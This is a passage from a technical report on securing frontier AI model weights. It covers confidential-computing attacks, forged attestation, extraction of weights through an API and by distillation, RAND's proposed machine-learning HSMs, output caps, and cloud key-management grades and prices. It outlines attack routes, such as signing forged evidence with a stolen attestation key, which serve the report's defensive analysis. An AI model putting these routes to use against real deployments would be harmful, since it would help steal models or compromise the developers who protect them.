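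Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. NVIDIA's position is hard to reconcile with theirs. In a white paper published two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks," but list protection against interposers on PCIe and DDR memory among the goals of confidential computing. NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers for the DDR protection, which they do not promise.

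The exclusion is understandable, since stronger memory protection reduces speed and takes up storage. But it leaves a gap for a developer who worries mainly about the people who operate the building. The equipment fits within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for even an amateur attacker, although an amateur would lack the skill and access. A cloud provider can guard its server rooms and vet its technicians, but that does not help when the model runs on a customer's premises.

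### Forged evidence from a stolen attestation key

Stealing an attestation key can be worse than reading one server's memory, because the key lets a thief impersonate a protected machine. The verifier's checks work only if the key never leaves a genuine chip. A thief who has it can run any software on an ordinary computer and sign a report containing a copied approved measurement, the current challenge, and the thief's own transport key. The HSM then unwraps the data key as usual, and the key service encrypts it to the thief's transport key.

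The thief still needs the encrypted weights and any login the key service requires, but attestation no longer stops them. Tying the GPU's report to the CPU's evidence does not necessarily help, because the thief can request a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere and include it in the evidence that the stolen CPU key signs.

If the release policy accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief doesn't need access to the developer's own servers and can instead buy a server, open it in private and extract its key. The developer can prevent this by accepting only processors on a list of known machines, so that the thief has to get to one of those. But a large cloud provider may not tell customers which machines it will use, and the list has to change whenever hardware is replaced. Chip makers can revoke a stolen key once they know about the theft, but a careful thief would use it only briefly.

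GPUs have their own attestation keys. Nertney explains that NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each H100 and destroys every other copy. The chip generates an attestation key at every full reset and certifies it with the identity key. An interposer on the host's memory does not expose these keys, but a policy that checks the CPU and GPU together is only as reliable as the weaker of the two.

### Copying a model through its answers

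Even perfect memory encryption would not stop someone from learning about a model by using it, because the customer has to be able to read its answers. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of two older OpenAI models through the company's public interface. At its last step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary:

*z* = *U h*,

where *h* is a list of *d* internal numbers, *U* is the final table of weights and *z* is the list of scores. The vocabulary is usually much larger than *d*, so the scores can vary in only *d* independent ways. By collecting enough of them, the team worked out *d* and recovered *U*, apart from a transformation that the scores cannot reveal. It cost less than $20 in queries. The attack relied on details that the interface returned about the scores, which providers can withhold, and *U* is only a small part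 of a large model.

Distillation, which trains an imitation on the model's answers, is a greater commercial danger because it needs only the text of those answers. It doesn't reproduce the original weights, and the imitation may be worse on subjects the questions didn't cover, but it can transfer valuable skills. Providers can look for suspicious accounts and limit how many questions each may ask. However, a competitor can spread the questions over many accounts, and each request may look like an ordinary customer's.

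## Hardware that would hold the weights themselves

When a key service releases a data key to a server, plaintext weights end up in that server's memory. In its 2024 report, RAND proposed a device that would keep the weights, not only their keys, inside a tamper-proof casing. The device would run the model internally and return only the answers. A thief with a stolen login could query the model, as a customer can, but could not obtain a key or a weight file.

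### RAND's HSM for machine learning

RAND offers these "HSM variants for ML" as one of two ways to store weights at SL5. The other is a completely isolated network, which at most 50 GB of data may leave each month by any route. RAND expects developers to train models on the isolated network and to use the new HSMs for all production work, including public services and installations on customers' premises. If a model is too large to train inside an HSM, staff would load the finished weights into one before moving them off the isolated network.

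The HSM would only answer requests and fine-tune the model on new examples. Fine-tuning is harder to allow safely. It uses a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the model's output is. RAND warns that an engineer who can run the model with any loss function and see the result can easily extract the weights. For example, the engineer could write a formula whose result is the value of one weight, then do the same for the next. The HSM would therefore accept only a limited set of loss functions and settings. Its circuits would enforce these limits, so a flaw in signed software could not remove them.

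RAND's main argument for the design is an analogy with root certificate authorities, the organizations whose digital signatures let browsers check that a website is genuine. Anyone who stole such an authority's private key could impersonate almost any site. The authorities therefore keep their keys in HSMs, which can sign certificates without revealing the key. RAND reasons that hardware could likewise run a model without revealing its weights. Nobody could reach the weights except through a few fixed operations, and a careless administrator would have fewer settings to get wrong. RAND considers this design "far more robust" than the other approaches in its report.

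Model weights are only partly comparable to a certificate authority's root key. A 4,096-bit root key takes up 512 bytes, about four billion times less than a 2 TB model. The authority can keep its key offline most of the time, but a popular model has to run around the clock. A signature also reveals nothing useful about the key, while a model's answers can help a competitor train an imitation. RAND acknowledges that its HSM would not prevent abuse of the normal interface.

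RAND asks for a casing that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6," which appears to be a mistake because the standard has only four levels. RAND's footnote cites only the standard. RAND may have meant FIPS level 4, which was the sixth level in IBM's original proposal. RAND adds that meeting the standard may not be enough and recommends asking national security agencies for specialized guidance.

### Sealing a frontier model in a box

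Nobody appears to have built an HSM that holds the weights themselves, and RAND knew of no implementation in 2024. Manufacturers cannot simply enlarge an existing HSM to hold a two-terabyte model.

The processors that run the model have to be inside the HSM's casing with the weights. An HSM that stored the weights and sent them to an ordinary GPU as needed would expose them and be far too slow. A model that uses all its weights for each token would need all of them sent each time. At 128 GB a second, roughly what the fastest PCIe connections carry in each direction, sending 2 TB of weights takes about 16 seconds. Seven Rubin GPUs, the fewest that could hold those weights, can read them from their own memory in about 13 milliseconds. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which shortens both times, but sending the weights would still take far longer.

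The designer must then decide how much to enclose. If each accelerator has its own casing, the accelerators must encrypt everything they send one another, which slows those transfers. A casing around a whole rack of 72 GPUs keeps those transfers inside. But a frontier service needs many racks, and if a model spans several of them, the racks would still have to encrypt the traffic between them.

A sealed rack is also difficult to cool. One B200 can draw 1,200 watts, so 72 of them can give off about 86 kilowatts of heat, not counting the CPUs and network switches. An HSM card usually draws a few tens of watts at most, and the epoxy that protects its core would trap a GPU's heat. Air vents and coolant pipes would carry the heat out but leave openings for a probe. A designer could instead circulate coolant in a closed loop inside the casing and pass the heat through the wall to a second loop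 outside.

Repairs are even harder. If 5 percent of accelerators failed each year, a rack of 72 would average three or four failures a year and have only about a 2.5 percent chance of having none. If opening the casing erases the weights, each repair puts the whole rack out of service until somebody reloads them. The owner could include spare accelerators and leave the broken ones in place, or seal accelerators individually and discard each one that fails, but both options are expensive. Replacing a device also requires a way to load the weights into a new one, which a thief might exploit. RAND left open whether one HSM should be able to copy its weights to another.

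An ordinary HSM has to erase only a few keys when its sensors detect a drill. A sealed Rubin GPU would have to overwrite up to 288 GB of memory. This would take about 13 milliseconds at the memory's full speed, but overwriting needs power, which the attacker may have cut. Encrypting the GPU's memory would reduce the job to erasing one key.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a way to protect a switched-off device without a backup battery. The device would derive its encryption key from physical measurements of its own casing, a technique known as a physical unclonable function. Cutting the casing would change the measurements, so the device could no longer produce the right key. Once the model is running, though, the weights are in memory as plaintext, so the device still needs sensors that can trigger an erasure. The paper also suggests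 that on-site inspections and video surveillance could help, but notes that there are limits to how thorough inspections can be.

Tamper-proof enclosures for AI accelerators are at an early stage of development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper on verifying how AI chips are used, still lists them among "proposed solutions." The start-up TamperSec is developing one. In a job advertisement, jonathan h wrote that TamperSec's product prevents even nanometer-scale changes to AI chips, but the advertisement sought engineers for design and prototyping.

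The closest existing design is the trusted loader in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper, but it relies on chips whose makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. Anthropic wants chip designers to build confidential computing into the accelerators themselves, so that developers would have to trust fewer components.

A more radical option is to manufacture chips with one model's weights built into the circuits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, raises this idea in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* as a way to make a chip that can run only particular models. The chip would not need to load weights, but the developer would have to send the weights to the factory and would need new chips for every new model.

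### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a protected facility instead of a sealed box. It is a preliminary draft, published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

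The weights would stay in Weight Enclaves, groups of isolated machines within a larger network that has no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single building. Any work that needs direct access to the weights takes place inside an enclave, including training, answering requests and studying the model's internal workings. Researchers cannot experiment with code interactively there, because every program must first pass tests and receive an approved signature.

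A network with no outside connections allows more kinds of work than RAND's HSM, but it does not suit a public chatbot, which has to serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and whose best models are worth more for internal work than for sale.

Each accelerator in an enclave must have a secure element, a small protected component that stores its keys where the host machine cannot read them. This is close to putting a tiny HSM in every accelerator. The accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can read, and it encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators. Tamper protection must cover every place where secret data exist as plaintext, including the computing cores and the memory. The draft lets each company choose the mechanism. It sets a minimum of FIPS level 3 for the devices that encrypt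 traffic between buildings, but no FIPS level for the accelerators.

Current accelerators do not meet these requirements, since NVIDIA's Blackwell still relies on the CPU's TEE and manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, and they urge AI companies to approach chip makers early in the design of new chips.

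Checking each program separately is not enough, because an intruder who controls the host may be able to copy the weights by running a sequence of individually harmless operations. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position, which reveals very little when run once but can be run for every position. The draft standard suggests two defenses.

- The accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, works this way and also removes the CPU from the list of components the owner has to trust.
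- The developer could combine many operations into a few larger programs, and verify that neither the programs nor any combination of them can leak the weights. This does not require the chip maker's help, but it may be more complicated for the developer.

Researchers associated with RAND have given different impressions of how soon such a facility could exist. In the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and thought the United States was still years away from having one. Nevo urged the government to release anti-tamper technology it had withheld from industry, and to start with small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. Nevo put the cost of full-scale facilities at tens of billions of dollars.

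RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that developers can already build SL5 facilities for running trained models with proven technologies. These include data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component meets its specification. This is closer to Nevo's view than it looks, because the proposal accepts fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The complete facility is still unproven, however, and RAND calls for detailed design and prototyping.

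### How long a capped connection takes to leak a model

RAND and the SL5 Task Force both want a limit on outgoing data that still works after other defenses have failed. A frontier model is far larger than the text a researcher needs to read, so a connection can be fast enough for the text but too slow to steal the model in a useful time. A physical limit, such as a cable that cannot carry more data, is best because an intruder who controls a server can change a limit set in its software. MIRI compares this to building a robot too weak to injure anyone even if its safety training fails.

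Over a year, RAND's SL3 limit of 400 KB an hour for researchers' own code comes to

400 KB × 24 × 365 ≈ 3.5 GB.

Along with this limit of 400 KB an hour, RAND mentions that researchers cannot read more than about 100 bits a second. The limit is about 890 bits a second, nearly nine times that reading speed.

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but models still work fairly well with the weights rounded to 4 bits, so a thief does not need the full-precision file. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will round the weights. A model that takes up 2 TB at 16 bits would shrink to 500 GB at 4 bits, which would take about 143 years to send at 400 KB an hour.

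That figure assumes a single channel. RAND suggests capping the number of accounts with an output allowance, for example at 50. If each account could send 400 KB an hour, a thief who controlled all 50 could copy the model in under three years. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month per researcher, which is more than three times what 400 KB an hour would allow. A researcher could use the whole quota in one day, so 50 of them could send out 50 GB at the start of a month.

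| What the thief copies | One channel at 400 KB an hour | 50 channels | 50 quotas of 1 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 2 TB model | 571 years | 11 years | 3.3 years |
| 4-bit copy, 500 GB | 143 years | 2.9 years | 10 months |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy, 125 GB | 36 years | 9 months | 2–3 months |
| 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight model, 35 GB | 10 years | 10 weeks | Within the first month |

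These examples are hard to reconcile with RAND's target for SL3, which is a total output of less than 1 percent of the model's size per year. For a 2 TB model, the limit is 20 GB a year. Fifty channels would allow 175 GB, and 50 monthly quotas would allow 600 GB.

The quarter-size theft in the table matters because many large models consist of separate *experts*, groups of weights that handle different inputs, so part of a model can be dangerous by itself. RAND recommends setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. At SL4, where a hardware limit covers every connection, RAND's example limit is 5 percent of the model's size per year. For a 2 TB model this allows 100 GB a year, enough to steal the whole 4-bit copy in five years. With the tenfold reduction, stealing the copy would take 50 years, and stealing a quarter of it would take about 12. RAND says the 5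 percent figure needs more research.

The argument is weaker still for small models. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, would take more than three years to leak at 5,000 bits a second, and a 4-bit copy would take half as long. A developer could lower the cap in proportion to the model's size, but researchers need to read about as much text from a small model as from a large one. RAND accepts that the method may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous.

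If a developer keeps the same model in several facilities, each with its own cap, a thief with access to all of them can take a different part from each, so the developer has to set the caps so that their combined total is low enough.

### The dispute over rate limits

The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about limiting output. Some thought it would be extremely useful for preventing theft without significantly restricting legitimate work. Others argued that it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

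The disagreement about harm depends largely on what the servers are for. A limit of 100 GB a year averages about 3.2 KB a second, or roughly 800 tokens a second at four bytes each, which is enough for 16 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second. A small research team could work within that limit, but a public service with millions of users could not.

RAND's proposal has this problem too. SL5 includes every SL4 measure, and RAND expects public services to run on its machine-learning HSMs, so under a strict reading the SL4 limit would also apply to those HSMs. A developer could argue that a device with no way to output its weights does not need such a tight limit. But without that limit, a flaw in the device could do more damage.

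Thiergart and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by keeping their enclaves off the internet. They do not set a figure for the cap, and they say a company will need other controls if its models are not much larger than the outputs it has to send. Automated research could produce enormous amounts of text, so they suggest removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending only summarized results. A strong model could also write a high-level plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out.

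The cap would make it harder to train one model in several buildings, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft standard, anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that distributed training may not be feasible under this rule. They mention a speculative alternative in which each site trains separately and the results are combined once a day using delivered drives.

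The experts who doubted that output limits work have a good case when the secret is small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that valuable training methods can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The data keys that decrypt a model are also small enough to get past an output cap, so the cap protects a large model only if those keys cannot leave the accelerators. The secure element in the draft standard is meant to keep them there.

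## What cloud providers sell, what it costs and which attackers it stops

AI developers can rent protection for the wrapping key from AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, but nobody yet sells a sealed device that holds the weights themselves. The provider can keep the key in ordinary software, in an HSM that many customers share (multi-tenant), or in an HSM reserved for one customer (single-tenant). The customer can also keep the key outside the provider's cloud and answer each request to use it.

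AES-256 is equally hard to break in all four cases, so customers who pay more are mostly buying control over the device and the accounts that can use it to decrypt.

### Who controls the key

| Grade | Who runs the device | Who can use or destroy a key | FIPS level | Attested key release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-protected key | The provider | Cloud accounts that the customer has authorized | 1 | Google, but not Azure |
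| Multi-tenant HSM | The provider | The same | 3 | AWS, Azure and Google |
| Single-tenant HSM | The provider maintains it, and the customer manages its users | The customer's HSM users or authorized cloud accounts, depending on the product | 3 | Azure Managed HSM and Google; with other products the customer has to build it |
| External key | The customer or an outside company | Cloud accounts can ask to use it, and its holder can refuse or destroy it | Depends on the device | Depends on the outside key manager |

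AWS has no software-protected grade in its KMS, which keeps customers' wrapping keys in shared HSMs by default.

The FIPS level does not help a buyer choose between a shared HSM and a single-tenant one, because both can be level 3. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service overview* gives level 3 for its HSM keys, and the Marvell devices behind Google Cloud's single-tenant service are also level 3. Microsoft lists the same level for Azure Cloud HSM, one of its two single-tenant products. Microsoft's certificate is under FIPS 140-3, while Google cites the older FIPS 140-2, whose last certificates became historical in September 2026. A developer who sells to the US government should therefore ask for the current certificate.

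"Single-tenant" can mean several things. In AWS CloudHSM, it means that a customer gets its own HSMs inside its private network. To set them up, the customer installs a signed certificate and changes the password of the HSM's administrative user, the "Crypto Officer," as AWS's Jeff Barr explained at the launch. After that, the customer uses the keys through a login that is independent of AWS, as Singh points out in *CloudHSM vs KMS*. AWS still installs the hardware, patches it and makes the backups.

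Customers can also connect AWS's KMS to their CloudHSM devices. This lets them use the KMS's access rules and logs, but any account with permission to call the KMS can then use the KMS keys stored on those devices without logging in to the HSM.

Google describes its single-tenant product as a dedicated cluster of HSM partitions. This does not make clear whether another customer's partition can be on the same circuit board. A buyer who needs a whole device should get Google to confirm in writing that it will provide one.

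Microsoft recently added audit logs that come from the HSM itself. *Azure Cloud HSM Hardware Audit Logging* (Chawro, 2026) presents them as an additional layer of evidence about administrative activity. They are valuable when an intruder controls the cloud account, because the intruder may also have access to the ordinary cloud logs.

Google Cloud and AWS both support external keys, which means the provider has to ask an outside key manager to unwrap each data key. Google Cloud also sells an add-on, Key Access Justifications, that shows the customer each request with a reason and lets the customer approve or deny it. The customer has to trust these reasons because Google supplies them. Google says its "integrity commitments" cover them.

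### What a higher grade does to a thief

| Thief | Software-protected key | Multi-tenant HSM | Single-tenant HSM with its own login | External key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies encrypted storage but has no login | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Has a production server's login | Gets the data key | Gets the data key | Gets the data key if the login includes HSM access | Gets the data key unless the outside manager refuses |
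| Controls the customer's cloud account | Can use the wrapping key | Can use the wrapping key | Must also find an HSM login | Must also get past the outside manager |
| Works for the provider and controls its key service | Might copy the wrapping key | Might use the key but should not be able to copy it | The same, with fewer opportunities | Can ask for data keys until the customer refuses |
| Controls the server running the model | Can copy the weights | Can copy the weights | Can copy the weights | Can copy the weights |

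Moving the wrapping key from software to a shared HSM mainly protects it from being copied. This does not help against a thief who already has a production server's login and wants one model.

A separate HSM login may only delay an intruder who has taken over the developer's cloud account. Production servers have to load the model automatically, so the login is usually stored somewhere they can read it. The intruder can often copy a server's disk, or start a new server with the same permissions, and find the login there. A separate login protects a checkpoint in long-term storage much better, because no server needs ongoing access to the login.

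An external key lets the developer cut off the provider's access, which is useful if an intruder gets into the provider's central systems or a government orders the provider to hand over data. But cutting off access blocks only later requests, and data keys already released still work. The external key manager is also another service that must be running before any model server can start.

### Current prices

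Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* has the most complete price list, effective from March 17, 2025. The table converts its hourly rates to monthly rates based on a 730-hour month.

| Grade | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-protected key | Not sold in its KMS | Charged by operation | $0.06 per key version a month |
| Multi-tenant HSM | Charged by key and request | $1 to $5 per key a month | $1 per AES-256 key version a month |
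| Single-tenant HSM | From $1.45 an hour per HSM (2017) | $3.20 an hour per pool (June 2026) | $4.79 an hour, or $3,500 a month |
| External key | Outside manager costs extra | No comparable list price | $3 per key version a month, plus the outside manager's charges |

The Azure price for a single-tenant HSM is for Managed HSM. According to CostBench's *Azure Key Vault pricing verification* (2026), it matched Microsoft's price page on June 13, 2026. It has apparently not changed since at least January 2023, when a customer quoted the same price from Microsoft's page (Dayeon's question on a Microsoft forum). The prices for shared Azure HSMs come from Infisical, which sells software for managing passwords and keys. Its list covers only RSA and elliptic-curve keys, not AES.

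The AWS figure of $1.45 was the starting price at launch, and prices can differ by region. AWS still charges by the hour for each HSM, with no upfront fee, but a buyer should get a current quote before relying on that figure.

Billing rules can matter more than the hourly price for a developer who is only storing old checkpoints. AWS does not charge for a cluster with no HSMs in it, or for the encrypted backups it keeps automatically. A developer could therefore wrap the data keys, remove the HSMs, and restore them from backup when somebody needs a checkpoint. Until then, a thief would have no running HSM to send requests to, though a thief with enough access might also be able to restore the backup.

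Azure Cloud HSM does not offer this saving. Microsoft's *Azure Cloud HSM* warns that charges begin when the customer creates the cluster, even before activating it, and end only when the customer deletes it. Google also charges for a single-tenant instance whether or not the customer uses it.

Google charges separately for each version of a key, including disabled versions and those scheduled for destruction. A developer who rotates a wrapping key every year and keeps the old versions to unwrap old checkpoints therefore pays for one more version each year. At these prices the added cost is trivial, so it is no reason to destroy a version that the developer may still need.

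A single-tenant Google instance includes 15,000 key versions and unlimited operations. Ignoring the small charge for operations on shared HSM keys, which are $1 each, the single-tenant instance becomes cheaper once a customer needs about 3,500 keys. An AI developer with a few dozen models doesn't need that capacity, so it would be paying for the isolation.

### A monthly bill for two regions

Suppose a developer wants single-tenant HSMs in two regions, so that a failure in one region does not stop its model from loading. AWS rents HSMs individually, so the developer rents two in each region. An Azure pool or a Google instance is a group of HSMs, so one pool or instance in each region is enough.

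| Service | Calculation | Monthly bill | Per accelerator-hour, for 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudHSM, at the 2017 price | 4 × $1.45 × 730 | $4,234 | 0.58 cents |
| Azure Managed HSM | 2 × $3.20 × 730 | $4,672 | 0.64 cents |
| Google single-tenant Cloud HSM | 2 × $4.7945 × 730 | $7,000 | 0.96 cents |

The last column divides each bill by the 730,000 accelerator-hours that 1,000 accelerators provide in a month. Accelerator prices vary widely with the chip and contract length, but at any rental price above $1 an hour, the HSMs add less than 1 percent to the accelerator bill. At an assumed price of $4 an hour, the accelerators cost $2.92 million a month and the HSMs add 0.15 to 0.24 percent.

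Shared HSMs would cost the developer $2.27 a month in the earlier example, where 100 servers each unwrap 30 data keys a day and so make about 90,000 requests a month. Of that, $2 pays for one Google wrapping key in each region and 27 cents pays for the requests. The private instances cost about 3,000 times as much, but the difference is still less than $7,000 a month.

Running the model under confidential computing costs far more than either. If it reduces throughput by 3 to 5 percent, the developer loses the work of 30 to 50 of the 1,000 accelerators, worth $88,000 to $146,000 a month at the same assumed price. The HSM bill also excludes the staff who manage the HSM's users, test recovery and review logs, and one security engineer in the United States probably costs more than the HSMs.

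### Microsoft's Integrated HSM

Microsoft now puts a small HSM chip of its own design in every new Azure server. According to Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency*, each server can create, store and use keys entirely within the hardware, and the keys should never appear in the memory of the host or the customer's virtual machine. Key Vault and Managed HSM still centrally create keys, set policies and retire old keys.

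For model weights, the advantage is that the data key could stay in the chip instead of passing into the server's memory. A thief who breaks into the server would then have to copy terabytes of weights off the server instead of a 32-byte key, and outgoing-data limits and traffic alarms have a reasonable chance of catching a transfer that large.

This works only if the chip decrypts the whole weight file. Loading 2 TB in ten minutes requires decrypting about 3.3 GB a second, or less per server if the developer splits the model among several. Microsoft says customers will not have to trade performance for protection, but its announcement includes no throughput figure. If the chip is too slow, it can unwrap the data key and pass it to the CPU, but this puts the key back in memory. Microsoft planned to offer the chip through its V7 virtual machines, so a model developer should also check that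 the GPU servers it rents provide access to the chip.

Microsoft says it designed the chip to meet FIPS 140-3 level 3, but a buyer who needs a certificate should ask whether the chip has one. The chip comes with the server, so Microsoft contrasts it with a "premium add‑on."

Microsoft has been publishing the design of its Integrated HSM through the Open Compute Project, where companies share data-center hardware designs. It promised to release the firmware, driver and supporting software, and has put the firmware on GitHub with an independent audit report. *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security* (Russinovich and Dighe, 2026) presented the open-source technology on October 13, 2026. Marvell and Oracle have joined Microsoft in a working group on the subject, according to Design & Reuse's *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group*.

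One of Aumasson and Majeri's complaints about HSMs is that outsiders usually can't review the code. Publishing the firmware addresses this, but a customer still has to know that the chip in a particular server is running that code. Microsoft says customers can check this through attestation. Customers learn little from this check unless the firmware also has a reproducible build.

### Products for model owners

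Some companies sell complete packages for protecting weights on machines that the developer does not control. These packages combine the attested key release described earlier with encryption tools and support.

Fortanix aims its Confidential AI product at developers who want to install models in customers' own data centers. The developer encrypts the weights, code and settings and packages them in a confidential VM. Fortanix says it keeps the encryption key in its own FIPS 140-2 level 3 HSM and releases keys only after checking both the CPU and the GPU. It says a customer can install the HSM on its premises or use it as an online service. Fortanix lists the voice-AI company ElevenLabs as a customer in its marketing.

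Fortanix promises more than the technology supports. It says that no administrator, cloud operator or privileged insider can access the weights. NVIDIA, whose hardware the product uses, does not claim to protect against physical attacks or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service. Fortanix also says that if the machine deviates at all from its approved state, the product revokes the key and stops the model. That may work for changes that the attestation measures, but it may not stop an intruder who takes over the approved software after launch.

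Fortanix advertises that a developer can package a model once and send it to any number of companies. Every installation then contains the same secret, so a thief needs to succeed at only one customer to steal the model and can choose the one with the weakest building security.

The AI cloud company Corvex launched Secure Model Weights on March 12, 2026, for developers who run models on other companies' servers. According to BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* (2026), the product uses NVIDIA's confidential computing and Intel TDX, and checks the hardware before decrypting the model. Corvex built it on Confidential Containers, an open-source project, so outsiders can inspect at least that part. The product exchanges keys using ML-KEM, a post-quantum method.

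Corvex claims that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, so that even the company that owns the servers can't read them. NVIDIA's documents contradict this for the H100, which keeps plaintext in its memory, and the B200 almost certainly does too. A developer considering the product should ask which GPU it will run on. The developer should also ask where Corvex keeps the wrapping key, because attestation and post-quantum key exchange work equally well with a key stored in ordinary software.

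Neither company advertises a standard price, so they are hard to compare with the large clouds. The large clouds are also adding similar features. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that customers of Google's Confidential Space can now have Intel check a machine's attestation evidence before the machine receives keys. This takes one role away from Google, so an intruder in its attestation service could no longer approve a false machine alone. Google still supplies the servers and, unless the customer uses an external key, the key service. Confidential Space also now supports NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs.

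### How the grades compare with RAND's security levels

RAND's security levels include rules for storing weights and keys, but these do not correspond to the providers' prices. RAND does not call for an HSM at SL2, and at SL3 it is more concerned with who else uses the device.

| Level | What RAND asks for | Lowest grade that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encryption of at least 128 bits, on a best-effort basis | Software-protected key |
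| SL2 | Encryption of at least 256 bits, with all keys in a key management system | Software-protected key |
| SL3 | Weights and keys on devices that no other organization uses, and a cloud network for sensitive data only | Single-tenant HSM on its own hardware |
| SL4 | Physically isolated storage, and a key that the TEE creates and never lets out | No standard product |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network or an HSM built for machine learning, and keys that nobody can recover if lost | No standard product |

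These are the lowest grades that satisfy the storage rules. A developer who bought them would still need RAND's other measures, such as background checks and limits on copying, to reach the level.

A key that costs six cents a month appears to be enough for SL2. However, one sentence in RAND's rules asks for cryptographic protection "beyond just programmatic access control," such as a key that depends on a password or a physical login device. A cloud KMS normally authorizes requests by checking the caller's permissions, which is programmatic access control. RAND probably did not mean to exclude cloud services, since its example of a key management system is one of Google's. But a developer who lets the storage service decrypt files automatically for any authorized account is following the rule only loosely.

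**SL3** is the level at which the choice of HSM matters. RAND says that devices holding weights, or information critical to their security such as encryption keys, must not be "shared with other organizations, as is common in cloud providers." Multi-tenant HSMs, including those behind AWS's KMS, fail this requirement as worded. So does a private partition on a board that other customers use, so whether Google's "dedicated cluster" passes depends on exactly what Google means by the term.

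The Ledger attack is the best argument for the rule. On a shared HSM, an attacker who broke in through one customer and repeated the attack might get every other customer's keys. The rule may still seem excessive, because a certified HSM that keeps its customers apart could be safer than a badly run private one. RAND says its benchmarks should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them, so a developer could defend an exception, but it would have to explain why saving a few thousand dollars a month was worth it.

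A private HSM alone does not meet even the storage rules at SL3. The servers that hold the weights must be private too, and RAND gives AWS GovCloud, not standard AWS, as an example of a suitable network. RAND also says that no third-party service may have access to the weights. A provider that stores the encrypted file and can also unwrap its data key arguably has such access, which is a reason to use an HSM with its own login or an external key.

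SL3 also requires two independent security layers, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. A shared HSM and a private one from the same provider would not count as independent if one cloud administrator could use both. An external key comes closer to meeting the requirement if different people manage it with different logins.

**SL4.** RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet this level's isolation rules, though a "more boutique service" might. The rules require at least a separate room for the developer's hardware and a physical limit on data leaving the building or device that holds the weights, and no grade of HSM provides either.

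Providers build special systems for large customers. Lugani and Narjala describe Google's work with Apple to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers, using Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, Google's own security chip and open-source host software that the companies engineered together. Apple's aim is to protect its users' data, so the system does not prove that Google could meet SL4 for weights. But a frontier developer spends enough on computing to ask for a similar system.

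RAND also requires the TEE to create the key itself and be the only place that stores it, which rules out ordinary attested release.

Microsoft's Integrated HSM might come closer to what RAND wants. It supports TDISP, a standard that lets a confidential VM connect securely to a device in the same server and treat it as trusted. A developer could argue that the chip then belongs to the TEE, and that a key created there never leaves it. But RAND also wants the TEE to resist physical attacks, and the server's main memory would still be exposed to interposers like those used in TEE.fail.

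**SL5.** Machines on the isolated training network that RAND describes cannot use cloud HSMs because they have no outside connection. The rule against recovering lost keys also conflicts with features that cloud customers usually want. AWS automatically backs up CloudHSM, and both AWS and Google delay destroying keys.

The same RAND rule, which bars any "alternative access or key retrieval systems," could seem to forbid the two-region setup priced above, because that setup keeps the same key in a second HSM. A sensible reading would allow the second HSM if it has the same access rules as the first, since it gives nobody a new way in. The rule would forbid a backup that a provider's support staff could restore for a customer who had lost every login, because a thief could impersonate that customer.

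## How charging extra for protection affects the security of frontier weights

Cloud providers sell the stronger forms of key protection as upgrades, so each AI developer decides how much to buy. If a developer buys too little, a thief can steal its model and use it to harm people who had no say in the purchase. The extra charge adds to this risk only if it deters developers from buying protection, and it probably doesn't deter them from buying an HSM.

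### What the extra charge pays for

A single-tenant HSM is reserved for one customer whether or not that customer uses it. If a provider gave one to every account, it would have to recover the cost from thousands of businesses that need only a shared device. Charging separately means the customers who want isolation pay for it, and it gives the provider a reason to develop it. Confidential computing, for example, needed new processors, drivers and attestation services before anybody could use it, and early buyers help pay for them.

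Protection that starts as a paid upgrade can later become standard. Microsoft rented out HSMs for years before it began putting a small one in every new Azure server, but it is unclear whether the rental income helped pay for those chips.

A higher price also rations scarce hardware. If there are too few servers with confidential GPUs, they go to the customers who will pay the most, and those customers may not have the most dangerous models. A bank worried about its customers' records could outbid a small laboratory whose model might help someone make a biological weapon.

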